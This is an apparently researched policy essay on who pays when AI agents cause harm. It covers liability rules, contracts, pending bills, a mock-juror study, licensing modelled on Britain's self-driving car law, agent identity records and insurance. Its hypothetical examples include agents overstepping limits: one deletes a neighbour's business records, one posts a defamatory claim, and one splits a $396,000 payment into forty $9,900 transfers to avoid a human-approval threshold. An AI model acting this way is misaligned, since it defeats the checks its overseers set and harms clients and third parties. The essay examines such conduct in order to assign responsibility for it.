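Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through the choices people make at five layers. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists these as the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care it gets after release. This checklist helps identify everyone who contributed to a harm, but it doesn't by itself determine how much each should pay.

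Dividing liability badly can leave nobody with a reason to be careful. In the earlier example of the payment agent, safeguards cost $10,000 and reduce expected harm by $15,000. If the developer and the deployer always split the damages equally, whichever one buys the safeguards saves only $7,500 in expected damages, so neither buys them.

Dividing the loss by fault solves this. If the developer has taken proper care, a deployer that skips the safeguards is the only party at fault and faces the whole $20,000 of expected damages, so it buys them. But a court again has to decide what each party should have done.

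Joint and several liability protects a victim who can't collect from one of the wrongdoers. The best combination is probably to divide the final bill by fault but let the victim collect the full amount from any firm that was at fault. The drawback is that a solvent firm that was only slightly careless may have to pay a bankrupt partner's share.

### How contracts move the loss downstream

Firms can use contracts to change who ultimately pays, whatever a court decides. A developer can cap the damages it will pay a customer, or refuse to promise that its agent works properly. It can also demand an indemnity, a promise by the customer to reimburse the developer if somebody else sues it.

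Suppose an agent does $1,000,000 of harm to a stranger, and a court puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the deployer. If the deployer has agreed to indemnify the developer, it pays its own $400,000 and reimburses the developer's $600,000. As long as the deployer can pay, liability gives the developer no direct reason to make the model safer.

One of the largest builders of AI agents already uses such terms. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, describes how the company's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

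A contract between the developer and the deployer doesn't bind a stranger harmed by the agent, because it can't take away the rights of somebody who never agreed to it. The stranger can still sue the developer, which then has to recover the money from the deployer under the contract's indemnity. If the deployer is bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little and the developer bears the loss. In *Mersey Docks*, the hire contract described the crane driver as the stevedores' servant, but the judges didn't let that decide who had to pay the injured man.

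These contracts can do some good. A bank with a large security team may be better than the developer at preventing certain accidents, and may accept the risk in return for a lower price. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to be able to negotiate such terms, since both are usually corporations. That may be true of the bank, but the bakery will have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

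The Future of Life Institute proposes voiding any contract between businesses that moves a leading developer's liability onto others. This would protect the bakery but also prevent the bank's sensible bargain. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would be more flexible. It would ban terms that waive a deployer's rights or "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability. The ban doesn't mention indemnities, so courts would have to decide whether an indemnity that shifts all of a developer's liability counts as an unreasonable limit.

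### Four ways to write the rule

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. A victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A firm that modifies an AI system or sells it under its own brand can count as its manufacturer, as the software vendor Bodaty notes in *As AI-Agent Liability Lands on Deployers* (2026). If two firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from either, and neither can use a contract to escape the victim's claim.

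The Directive therefore covers flaws in the model fairly well, although it allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. It usually doesn't apply to a deployer that merely gives an agent too much access, so the victim has to rely on national law. It also covers only certain losses suffered by individuals, mainly injury and damage to private property or data, so PocketOS couldn't use it to claim for its business database, and a renter couldn't claim for a missed meeting.

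The AI LEAD Act covers financial and reputational losses too. Its sponsors introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Like the Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it this term.

Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill defines design to include unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the system, which would make it harder for a developer to treat an agent's surprising behaviour as separate from its product.

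Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The definition of a deployer includes people who use AI for their own purposes, so the same test would apply to users.

The bill is poorly suited to cases where an agent is given excessive access or reckless instructions. A shop that gives its agent an unnecessarily powerful password has probably neither modified the agent nor intentionally misused it, so the shop would probably not be liable under the bill. A user who tells the agent to do "whatever it takes" may also avoid liability. The developer could be liable if the product was dangerous under foreseeable misuse. The shop and the user could still be liable under state negligence law, because the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict.

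The bill gives deployers a reason to choose suppliers carefully. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge has to dismiss the case against a deployer that did nothing wrong, but if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place. A shop that buys a cheap agent from a company nobody can sue would therefore take on that company's liability risk.

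The rule for cases where the developer and the deployer are both at fault is confusing. Each can be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", but under ordinary joint and several liability, either one could owe the whole loss. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of a broader AI law, released in March 2026, has similar rules for developers, deployers and contracts, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

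On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be liable even if they took reasonable care, which would help victims who can't find out how a company trained or tested its model.

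Colorado has gone furthest towards dividing liability by fault, but only for discrimination. Its 2026 law on automated decisions, which replaces the state's earlier AI Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. When an AI system materially influences an important decision and someone sues under the state's antidiscrimination law, the court decides how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. If a biased hiring tool costs an applicant $100,000 and the developer is 70% at fault, the developer's share is $70,000 and the employer's is $30,000. If each pays only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the applicant gets $30,000.

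| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Developer | Deployer | If both are liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Adopted; covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Strictly liable for defects | Liable if it counts as a manufacturer | Victim can collect everything from either |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Liable for carelessness, and strictly for dangerous defects | Liable for substantial modification or intentional misuse, or in place of a developer that can't answer for the harm | Unclear |
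| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Liable even if careful | Not the draft's main target | Not settled |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Bears its share of fault for discrimination | Bears its share of fault for discrimination | Divided by relative fault |

Other American states are also split. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* finds that some have proposed joint liability for developers and deployers, while others would protect companies that follow recognised practices for managing risk.

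### Where mock jurors put the blame

In American trials, juries often decide how to divide fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested how jurors might do this when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each person two of four imaginary cases. Every case involved a $100,000 loss and an AI that a single company had both developed and deployed.

| Case | What happened | Answers that put some fault on the AI |
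|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to trick her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI's warning to see a doctor, and fasted on a friend's advice | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
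| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records | 37.1% |

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. About 36% put some of it on the AI in at least one case. They did so more often in the last two cases, which the researchers had designed so that the company was a cause of the harm. People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were only slightly more likely to blame the AI, if at all.

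In the second phase, the researchers ruled out the AI, which can't legally bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again.

Three respondents had initially divided liability for the leaked manuscript identically, with 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. They then removed the AI's share in different ways. One moved the 15% to the company. Another divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

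These choices would greatly affect how much the author recovers. Suppose the editor has no money and each defendant pays only its own share. The author would get $55,000 under the first participant's division and $30,000 under the third's. With joint and several liability, the author could collect $90,000 or $75,000, respectively, from the company. That rule protects the author if the editor can't pay, but the author would still get $15,000 less under the third participant's division because it assigns the author more of the blame.

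Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved at least part of its share to someone other than the company: 31 to the user, 23 to the victim and 17 to both. This count includes people who spread the AI's share proportionally among the other parties. After allowing for that, blame still moved towards the user or victim in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The 27% figure is the better measure of a tendency to favour the company, but the 73% figure matters more if the law is meant to make the company answer for everything its AI does.

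After the AI was ruled out, the researchers compared pairs of parties that had each unintentionally contributed to the harm. In 84% of these comparisons, participants assigned at least as much fault to the party with the greater duty or ability to prevent the harm. Assigning the shares at random would have produced 58%. Jurors therefore seem to consider who could have prevented an accident, as Calabresi's test requires, though they don't necessarily compare what prevention would have cost.

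The third phase tested whether jurors would change their findings to get the result they wanted. Under joint and several liability, for example, a juror who feels sorry for the victim could make a rich company liable for the whole loss by assigning it 1% of the fault. The researchers taught some participants one of four rules with a threshold like this and showed them how their percentages would translate into money.

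Few participants took advantage of this. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned rules without thresholds. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for everything, and justified this by assuming the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though nothing in the case suggested it had.

Across all four rules, learning about a threshold raised the chance of a result favouring the victim by 3.9 percentage points. The effect of joint and several liability on its own was close to zero, but the margin of error ranged from a 6.4-point fall to a 7.5-point rise, so a large effect is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. The experiment also didn't tell participants who could pay, whereas real jurors might guess that an AI company can and a restaurant owner can't.

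Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. The experiment supports this for cases where blame moves to a user who can't pay. But it can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer, because one company played both roles. The participants also had university degrees and decided alone, without discussing the case as real jurors do.

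Joint and several liability doesn't help when blame shifts to the victim, as it did in 40 of the 97 answers. A judge could address this shift more directly by telling jurors to count the AI's conduct as the company's, much as the Pennsylvania court added the employee's fault to the employer's.

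## Licences and registers that name an answerable party

A licence identifies who is responsible for an activity before any harm occurs. The named person or firm accepts that responsibility, shows that it meets certain conditions, and can later lose the licence. Courts, by contrast, divide a loss only after the harm, once a victim has found somebody to sue.

The prospect of losing a licence can deter a firm that damages alone would not. In the earlier example, a firm with $400,000 wouldn't spend $10,000 on safeguards for its payment agent, because they cut its expected damages by only $6,000. Suppose that after an accident its owners could let it go bankrupt, start a new company and earn another $300,000 in the same business. If an accident also barred them from getting a new licence, the safeguards would be worth a further $4,500 to them, because they make an accident 1.5 percentage points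 less likely. The total benefit of $10,500 would be just enough to justify the spending. But if the regulator refused the owners a licence only half the time, the total would be $8,250 and they would skip the safeguards.

A licensing authority can also act when the victim chooses not to sue, as Hugging Face did.

### Britain's model for self-driving cars

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out such a scheme. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle, or a type of vehicle, to drive itself only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road. An authorisation covers particular features in particular places and conditions, so a car might be allowed to drive itself on motorways but not in towns.

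Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, which is the company or person with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal when it drives itself. The entity must be competent, of good repute and of good financial standing. Good financial standing, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), means having enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator, and pay penalties and redress. A public register records the entity's name, and no authorisation takes effect until it is in the register.

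The Act provides for a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems on journeys where nobody on board could take over. The self-driving entity roughly corresponds to an AI agent's developer, and the operator to its deployer. In cars that need somebody in the driver's seat, that person is mostly immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

An authorised car that runs a red light commits a "traffic infraction" if a human driver who did the same would have committed an offence or incurred a penalty charge. The regulator doesn't have to show that anyone at the company was careless or intended the car to run the light, so it avoids most of the difficulty courts have in applying carelessness and intent to machines. The regulator can demand documents, require the company to make staff available for interview and, with a warrant, search the premises. It can then choose from several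 sanctions.

| Sanction | When it is available | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance notice | After an infraction or a breach of the conditions | The company must take steps to prevent a repeat |
| Redress notice | The same, if road users suffered "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance" | The company must put things right or compensate them |
| Monetary penalty | The same as for a compliance notice, or if the company ignores a notice | The company pays the government, up to a limit that may depend on its turnover |
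| Suspension or withdrawal | After an infraction or breach, or if the vehicle no longer meets the test; suspension is also possible on suspicion, during an inquiry | The vehicle loses its legal status as self-driving |
| Prosecution | If the company gives false safety information or withholds what it had to provide | Up to 5 years in prison, or 14 if the missing facts would have revealed a heightened risk of an accident that then kills or seriously injures someone |

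The company can appeal to a tribunal against any of the first four. In an emergency, the government can suspend an authorisation before hearing the company's side.

The redress notice would have suited the travellers stuck at the rental counters in the PocketOS case, who mostly suffered inconvenience and would struggle to win damages for it.

The prison terms are for hiding the facts, not for bad driving. The company may also have to nominate an individual to answer for the information it provides. If the information is false, that individual is also guilty unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Careful monitoring creates evidence against a firm, but the Act handles this problem well because managers face the worst outcome if they conceal what the monitoring found.

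Nobody yet knows how well the scheme works, because the government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. In summer 2026 the government was still consulting on a draft. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A separate permit route for driverless taxis opened in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service didn't use it. Its cars have ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

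### Why software is harder to license

The British government can authorise ten thousand identical cars at once, so the number of copies of an agent isn't an obstacle to licensing it. Licensing is difficult because a stranger with a copy of the agent's files can alter them and start another thousand agents without telling anyone. Taxis are easier to license because nobody can duplicate one overnight, and the police can stop one and read its number plate.

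Software updates complicate licensing even for cars. The Department for Transport asked the public when a change to a car's software should require a new authorisation, and hasn't decided. An AI agent can change more often and in more ways, because its developer can replace the model while its deployer changes the instructions and tools. Requiring a new licence after every change would delay security fixes. Requiring one only when the agent gets new permissions would miss a switch to a model that is much better at hacking, so a regulator would probably have to test new models as well.

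Borders are also less of a problem for cars than for AI agents. British authorities can detain a car on a British road, but an agent can run on a server in one country for a principal in a second, and harm somebody in a third.

The biggest difference between self-driving cars and general-purpose AI agents is that driving is one job with its own rulebook. The consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that self-driving cars should match careful and competent human drivers, judged by behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. Regulators can also count crashes per mile. The paper cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. An AI assistant that both answers email and trades shares has no equivalent test, and nobody has a comparable way to count its mistakes.

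Licensing therefore looks more promising for particular jobs than for AI agents in general. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers licences for agents in the high-stakes fields of cybersecurity, finance and medicine. It adds that customers would need a way to link each agent they deal with to a licensed provider.

### Tracing an act back to a person

Suppose an AI agent posts a false claim that a restaurant poisoned its guests. Before the restaurant's owner can sue, they have to find out who is behind the agent.

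Licences and registers first need an identifier that shows which agent acted. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching one to some of an agent's outputs, so that people could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. The model's name isn't precise enough. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents built from the same release can share both its version tag and its hash, a short code calculated from the model's files. *How to Count AIs* gives the hypothetical example of a break-in where the logs identify the intruder as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". That entry wouldn't show that Anthropic ordered the break-in.

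A better identifier belongs to only one agent and comes with a secret cryptographic key. The agent signs its post with the key, and anyone can check the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever held the key made the post, though the key could have been stolen. The signature identifies a legal person only if somebody has reliably linked the key to one, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls identity binding. The paper deals separately with assurance about an agent's behaviour, which it calls certification.

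Suppose the identifier leads to a café across the street, whose owner denies having anything to do with the post. The next step is to look for a record of who delegated what to the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents carry verifiable proof of who authorised them and for what, in credentials that expire and can't be passed on by the agent. The record might show that the owner let the agent reply to reviews of the café until 30 June. That would be good evidence that the owner put the agent to work and that the post went beyond its task. It wouldn't establish what the owner hoped the agent would do, and if the permission was to "look after our reputation", it may not even show where the task ended.

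Such records often go wrong for mundane reasons. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), several people may share the account an agent uses, an agent may serve many users without anyone recording who set which task, or a company's systems may not connect the agent to any responsible person. The paper finds that mature technical standards can already close these gaps. That is encouraging for a company that manages its own agents, but identifying a stranger's agent is harder. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether the proposed schemes would work at scale, given their cost, the difficulty of fitting them into existing systems, and the risk of tampering.

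Finally, the restaurant's owner needs a log of what the agent did. It might show that the agent read a rumour on a forum at 2:10 and posted the claim at 2:11 without asking anyone. But the café keeps the log and has a reason to edit it. One precaution is to send a hash of each entry to an outside party straight away. If the café later changes an entry, it will no longer match the hash the outside party holds.

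This can prove that someone later tampered with a log, but not that the software recorded everything in the first place. An accurate log also doesn't prove that the café was careless, and where several firms' agents took part, the cause may remain in dispute even if the logs are complete. The logs must also still exist when a victim sues. Under the AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate bill on product liability, victims could sue up to four years after discovering the harm and its cause. A firm that deletes its logs every 90 days would no longer have the relevant ones by then.

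### The bills in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed parts of such a system, but nothing as complete as the British scheme.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for keeping an inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them and cutting off their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the standards would be voluntary for most other organisations and that NIST would have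 a year to write them.

The sponsors don't describe any new right to sue. But the standards could influence negligence cases, because a victim could point out that the deployer ignored a published federal standard that other firms follow.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he introduced on 21 July, is mainly about competition. Large online platforms would have to let users send AI agents to shop or manage accounts for them, on the same terms as the users themselves. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before using this access. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, providers would owe users duties of loyalty and care and would have to keep auditable records. The FTC could deregister providers that broke the rules. A provider certified by a recognised body would count as compliant unless somebody proved otherwise.

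Registration under this bill gives a provider access to platforms, so a provider that doesn't want the access has no reason to register. The bill doesn't deal with an agent that controls its user's browser and looks to the platform like the user. It also leaves open who bears the loss if a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than the user expected. The FTC would know which provider was behind the agent, but the user and the hotel would still have to resolve their dispute over the charge under existing law.

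The AI LEAD Act would also require a foreign developer to name a legal agent before offering an AI system in the United States. The agent would have to be a permanent US resident who agrees to receive court papers for the developer. The attorney general would keep a public register of these agents and could ask a court to stop a developer from deploying its system if it hadn't named one.

Having a representative would save victims the trouble of delivering court papers abroad. But the representative wouldn't owe the damages, and the bill doesn't require the developer to keep any money in the United States. A victim could therefore win and still collect nothing from the developer, although the bill would sometimes let them claim from the deployer.

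All three bills face the same January deadline as the Hawley–Murphy bill, and Axios reports that AI bills have made little headway this session.

### Agents with nobody to sue

Some principals will never register, and others will register and then disappear. For example, a start-up might fail while its agent keeps giving customers wrong advice from a server paid for a year in advance.

A schedule to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government withdraw an authorisation just by publishing its decision if the self-driving entity no longer exists or cannot be served with a notice. That is enough for cars, because their owners are still around to obey the law, but a published notice does not stop a program that is still running.

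Credentials that expire would work better. If an agent's access to customers' accounts lapses every month unless a person renews it, an abandoned agent soon loses access without anyone having to find its former owner. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends that organisations decide in advance what happens to an agent's credentials if the agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it.

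Anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can delete the part of the software that attaches an identifier. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to shut down or slow dangerous models, but the firms couldn't carry out such an order for a copy running on a stranger's computer.

Even an anonymous principal in a distant country usually needs something from a firm that courts can reach. The agent has to run on somebody's machine, and a fraudster has to get the money out. Lawmakers could therefore make cloud hosts, platforms or payment firms refuse agents that have no registered principal. Warner's bill would do this to a small extent, because a provider that the FTC struck off would lose its official access to the large platforms.

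Payment firms are probably the best place to start. They generally already have to check their customers' identities, and they could refuse an agent's instruction unless it came with a valid delegation record. This would help against fraud, but not against defamation or hacking, which can happen without a payment. A cloud host could cut off a hacking agent, but it may not know what its customers are running, and a determined attacker can use a computer at home.

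If gatekeepers refuse unregistered agents, the agents' operators also have a reason to pass them off as people. An agent that moves the mouse in an ordinary browser can be hard to tell from its user, so a gatekeeper would have to ask everyone for proof of identity, including people who have never used an AI agent.

### What registration costs

A full record of what somebody has delegated to an agent could reveal private matters, such as a request for a divorce lawyer, a loan application or a medical question about a lump. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests two ways to limit the loss of privacy. The principal's identity could be shown only to authorised parties, for instance when they need it for legal action, or the agent could reveal only that a real person is responsible for it.

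Liability requires a name, because the restaurant's owner can't sue someone identified only as "a real person". But whoever holds the names can leak them or give them up to an overreaching government. The British Act makes it a crime to disclose information that companies provide under the scheme, or to use it for another purpose, without permission. That should discourage misuse by officials, but it won't do much to stop hackers.

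Identity checks also burden small developers more heavily. If a cloud host has to spend $500 to verify who is behind an agent, it will do so for a customer who brings in $300,000 a year but may turn away a developer who brings in $300. The developer faces the same obstacle repeatedly if every host, platform and payment firm has to make its own check. A public register lowers the cost because they can all rely on one check.

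A gatekeeper may also refuse an agent for selfish reasons. A shopping platform with its own agent could block a rival's and call it a safety measure. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, presents the bill as a way for start-ups to compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies. The bill would require platforms to report refusals to the FTC, which could review them. Any duty to refuse unregistered agents should probably come with a duty like this to admit registered ones.

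Financial conditions could shut out small firms too. The Department for Transport addresses this for cars by matching the requirement to the scale of the deployment and accepting an overdraft or insurance in place of cash. Scale is a poor guide for AI agents, since a firm with three employees can run an agent that moves other people's savings. Matching the requirement to what the agent can access would make more sense. An agent that sorts holiday photos might need no registration, while the three-person firm would have to show that it could pay for a serious mistake, probably by buying insurance.

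## Insurance as a source of payment and of supervision

Liability insurance has two jobs: to pay victims when the firm behind an AI agent can't, and to make that firm more careful beforehand.

Supervision is harder for insurance to provide than payment, because an insured firm no longer pays for most of the harm it causes and so has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance makes firms safer overall only if the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard, a result that Trout (2025) calls a net regulatory effect in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*.

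### What the insurer has to see

In the earlier example of the payment agent, safeguards cost $10,000 and cut the expected loss from $20,000 to $5,000. If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, the premium equals the loss the insurer expects to cover.

An insurer that can verify the safeguards charges the firm $5,000 if it has them and $20,000 if it doesn't. The safeguards cost $10,000 and cut the premium by $15,000, so the firm buys them. An insurer that can't verify them has to charge the same premium either way. The safeguards then save the firm nothing, so it doesn't buy them, and the insurer, expecting this, charges $20,000.

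The firm pays $15,000 in total in the first case and $20,000 in the second. It should therefore be willing to spend up to $5,000 on an inspection that proves it has the safeguards.

A deductible, the part of each loss that the firm pays itself, can partly replace inspection. But the safeguards make an accident only 1.5 percentage points less likely, so the deductible would have to be about $667,000 before the firm had a financial reason to buy them. A firm with $400,000 couldn't pay that much, and a firm that could would be insured for only a third of a $1,000,000 loss.

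Poor information also leads to adverse selection, in which careful firms drop their insurance. Suppose half the firms have safeguards for reasons of their own, and the insurer charges every firm the average expected loss, $12,500. A careful firm then pays far more than its own expected loss of $5,000. Many careful firms will leave, and the premium will rise towards $20,000 for those that stay.

In a 2025 survey, the Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers collect little data on how customers use AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

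Even a crude premium can do some good. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that premiums based only on a company's size or the scale of its deployment still rise with activity. A firm whose premium goes up with each agent it adds has a reason to run fewer.

### Where insurers have reduced harm

American anaesthetists and their insurers responded to rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s by pooling confidential claims to learn which practices prevented deaths. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted those practices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other improvements in medicine contributed to the fall.

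Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements, and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably financed the criminals behind the attacks.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved, though it took them about two decades. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they agree on certain controls to require, such as a second login step.

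### One policy, from the first test to the claim

Suppose a bookkeeping firm wants cover for an agent that pays its clients' bills.

The underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, could start by reviewing the permissions the firm gives its agent, its approval rules and its staff training. Trout and colleagues recommend testing the agent as well. An underwriter might use a questionnaire to ask whether the agent has any defence against malicious instructions hidden in an invoice, but a test measures how many of a standard set of attacks succeed. The scores can partly replace claims history, which goes out of date quickly because agents change every few months.

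Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and publishes a standard for them, so they have a stake in this approach. AIUC requires certification under its standard for cover, and outside testers repeat the evaluations every quarter. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses based on an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and what its customers stand to lose.

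An insurer can also require detailed logs, and a large enough discount would outweigh a firm's fear of creating evidence against itself.

The policy might have a stated limit of $5 million but pay only $500,000 for losses involving AI, a gap described in Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* It might also cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the developer replaces that model, the bookkeeper could become uninsured without having done anything. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Read literally, that exclusion could apply to nearly every agent built on a large language model.

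The claim involves an agent that needs human approval for any payment above $10,000. A supplier demands $396,000 from a client while the staff are away, so the agent sends 40 payments of $9,900. The invoice turns out to be fake, and the client wants its money back. If an employee had done this, most people would say they had dodged the rule on purpose.

General liability insurance covers injury and property damage caused by an "occurrence", which means an accident. Lost money usually isn't property damage, so the bookkeeper's claim would probably fail for that reason alone. But whether there was an accident would matter if an agent had switched off a warehouse's freezers to save electricity and ruined the food. An article in the National Law Review warns that insurers may deny there was an occurrence because the customer deployed the AI intentionally. This argument seems weak, because drivers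 also set out intentionally, and a crash is still an accident unless they meant to crash.

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, generally pays only if the customer committed a wrongful act. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that an agent going rogue is unlikely to be enough unless its operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the problem. The bookkeeper probably meets this test because it set an approval rule that anyone could defeat by splitting a payment.

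Under strict or vicarious liability, a firm that was not at fault could owe damages that its insurance policy doesn't cover. Legislators who remove the need to prove fault should therefore check that insurers will cover liability without fault.

Many policies exclude intentional acts by the policyholder. Stewarts argues that policyholders should start from the position that an agent's autonomous conduct isn't their own intentional wrongdoing, because intent is a human state of mind. Courts haven't settled the point.

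A victim suing for fraud may want the court to treat the agent's intent as the firm's. But if the insurer can then use that intent to refuse payment under the policy's exclusion for intentional harm, the victim of a small firm wins a judgment that the firm cannot pay. Courts could avoid this by attributing the agent's act to the firm when deciding liability, but applying the exclusion only if a human at the firm meant the harm.

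A cyber policy might not help either. Insurers wrote these policies with intruders in mind, and the agent used valid credentials.

Even if a policy covers the loss, the insurer and the policyholder may disagree over how many events there were. Suppose the deductible is $10,000 per event. If the 40 payments are one event, the insurer pays $386,000, or less if a lower limit applies. If they are 40 events, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

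Insurers may also find it cheaper to defeat claims than to prevent harm. Trout describes how lawyers provided by cyber insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing findings with customers, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The customers then learned less about how to prevent the next breach. Trout proposes that governments require disclosure and make liability clearer.

### The market in late 2026

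The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for much of the American market. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes their scope.

| ISO form | Where it applies | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
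|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Both main parts of general liability cover | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | The personal and advertising injury part only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

These forms probably reach many agents already, since most run on generative models. Verisk is also considering exclusions written specifically for agents.

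By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited by Bloomberg Law, but had put few of them into use. The filings mostly show that insurers want the option to exclude AI claims. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to use the exclusions it had filed. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording is much broader than ISO's and would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if a victim merely mentioned AI in a complaint.

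Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the insurance broker Marsh told leading insurers in October that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. The article also cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policies neither mention nor exclude it. A victim may well be paid under silent cover, but insurers haven't priced the risk, so customers get no discount for running a safer agent.

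Specialist insurers sell coverage for AI risks. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million, and Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models also covers up to $50 million. The insurer Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy from 1 January 2027 that covers agents acting without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

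Nothing comparable exists for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to about $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Insurers specialising in AI estimate the biggest companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that cover worth billions for such liabilities does not exist.

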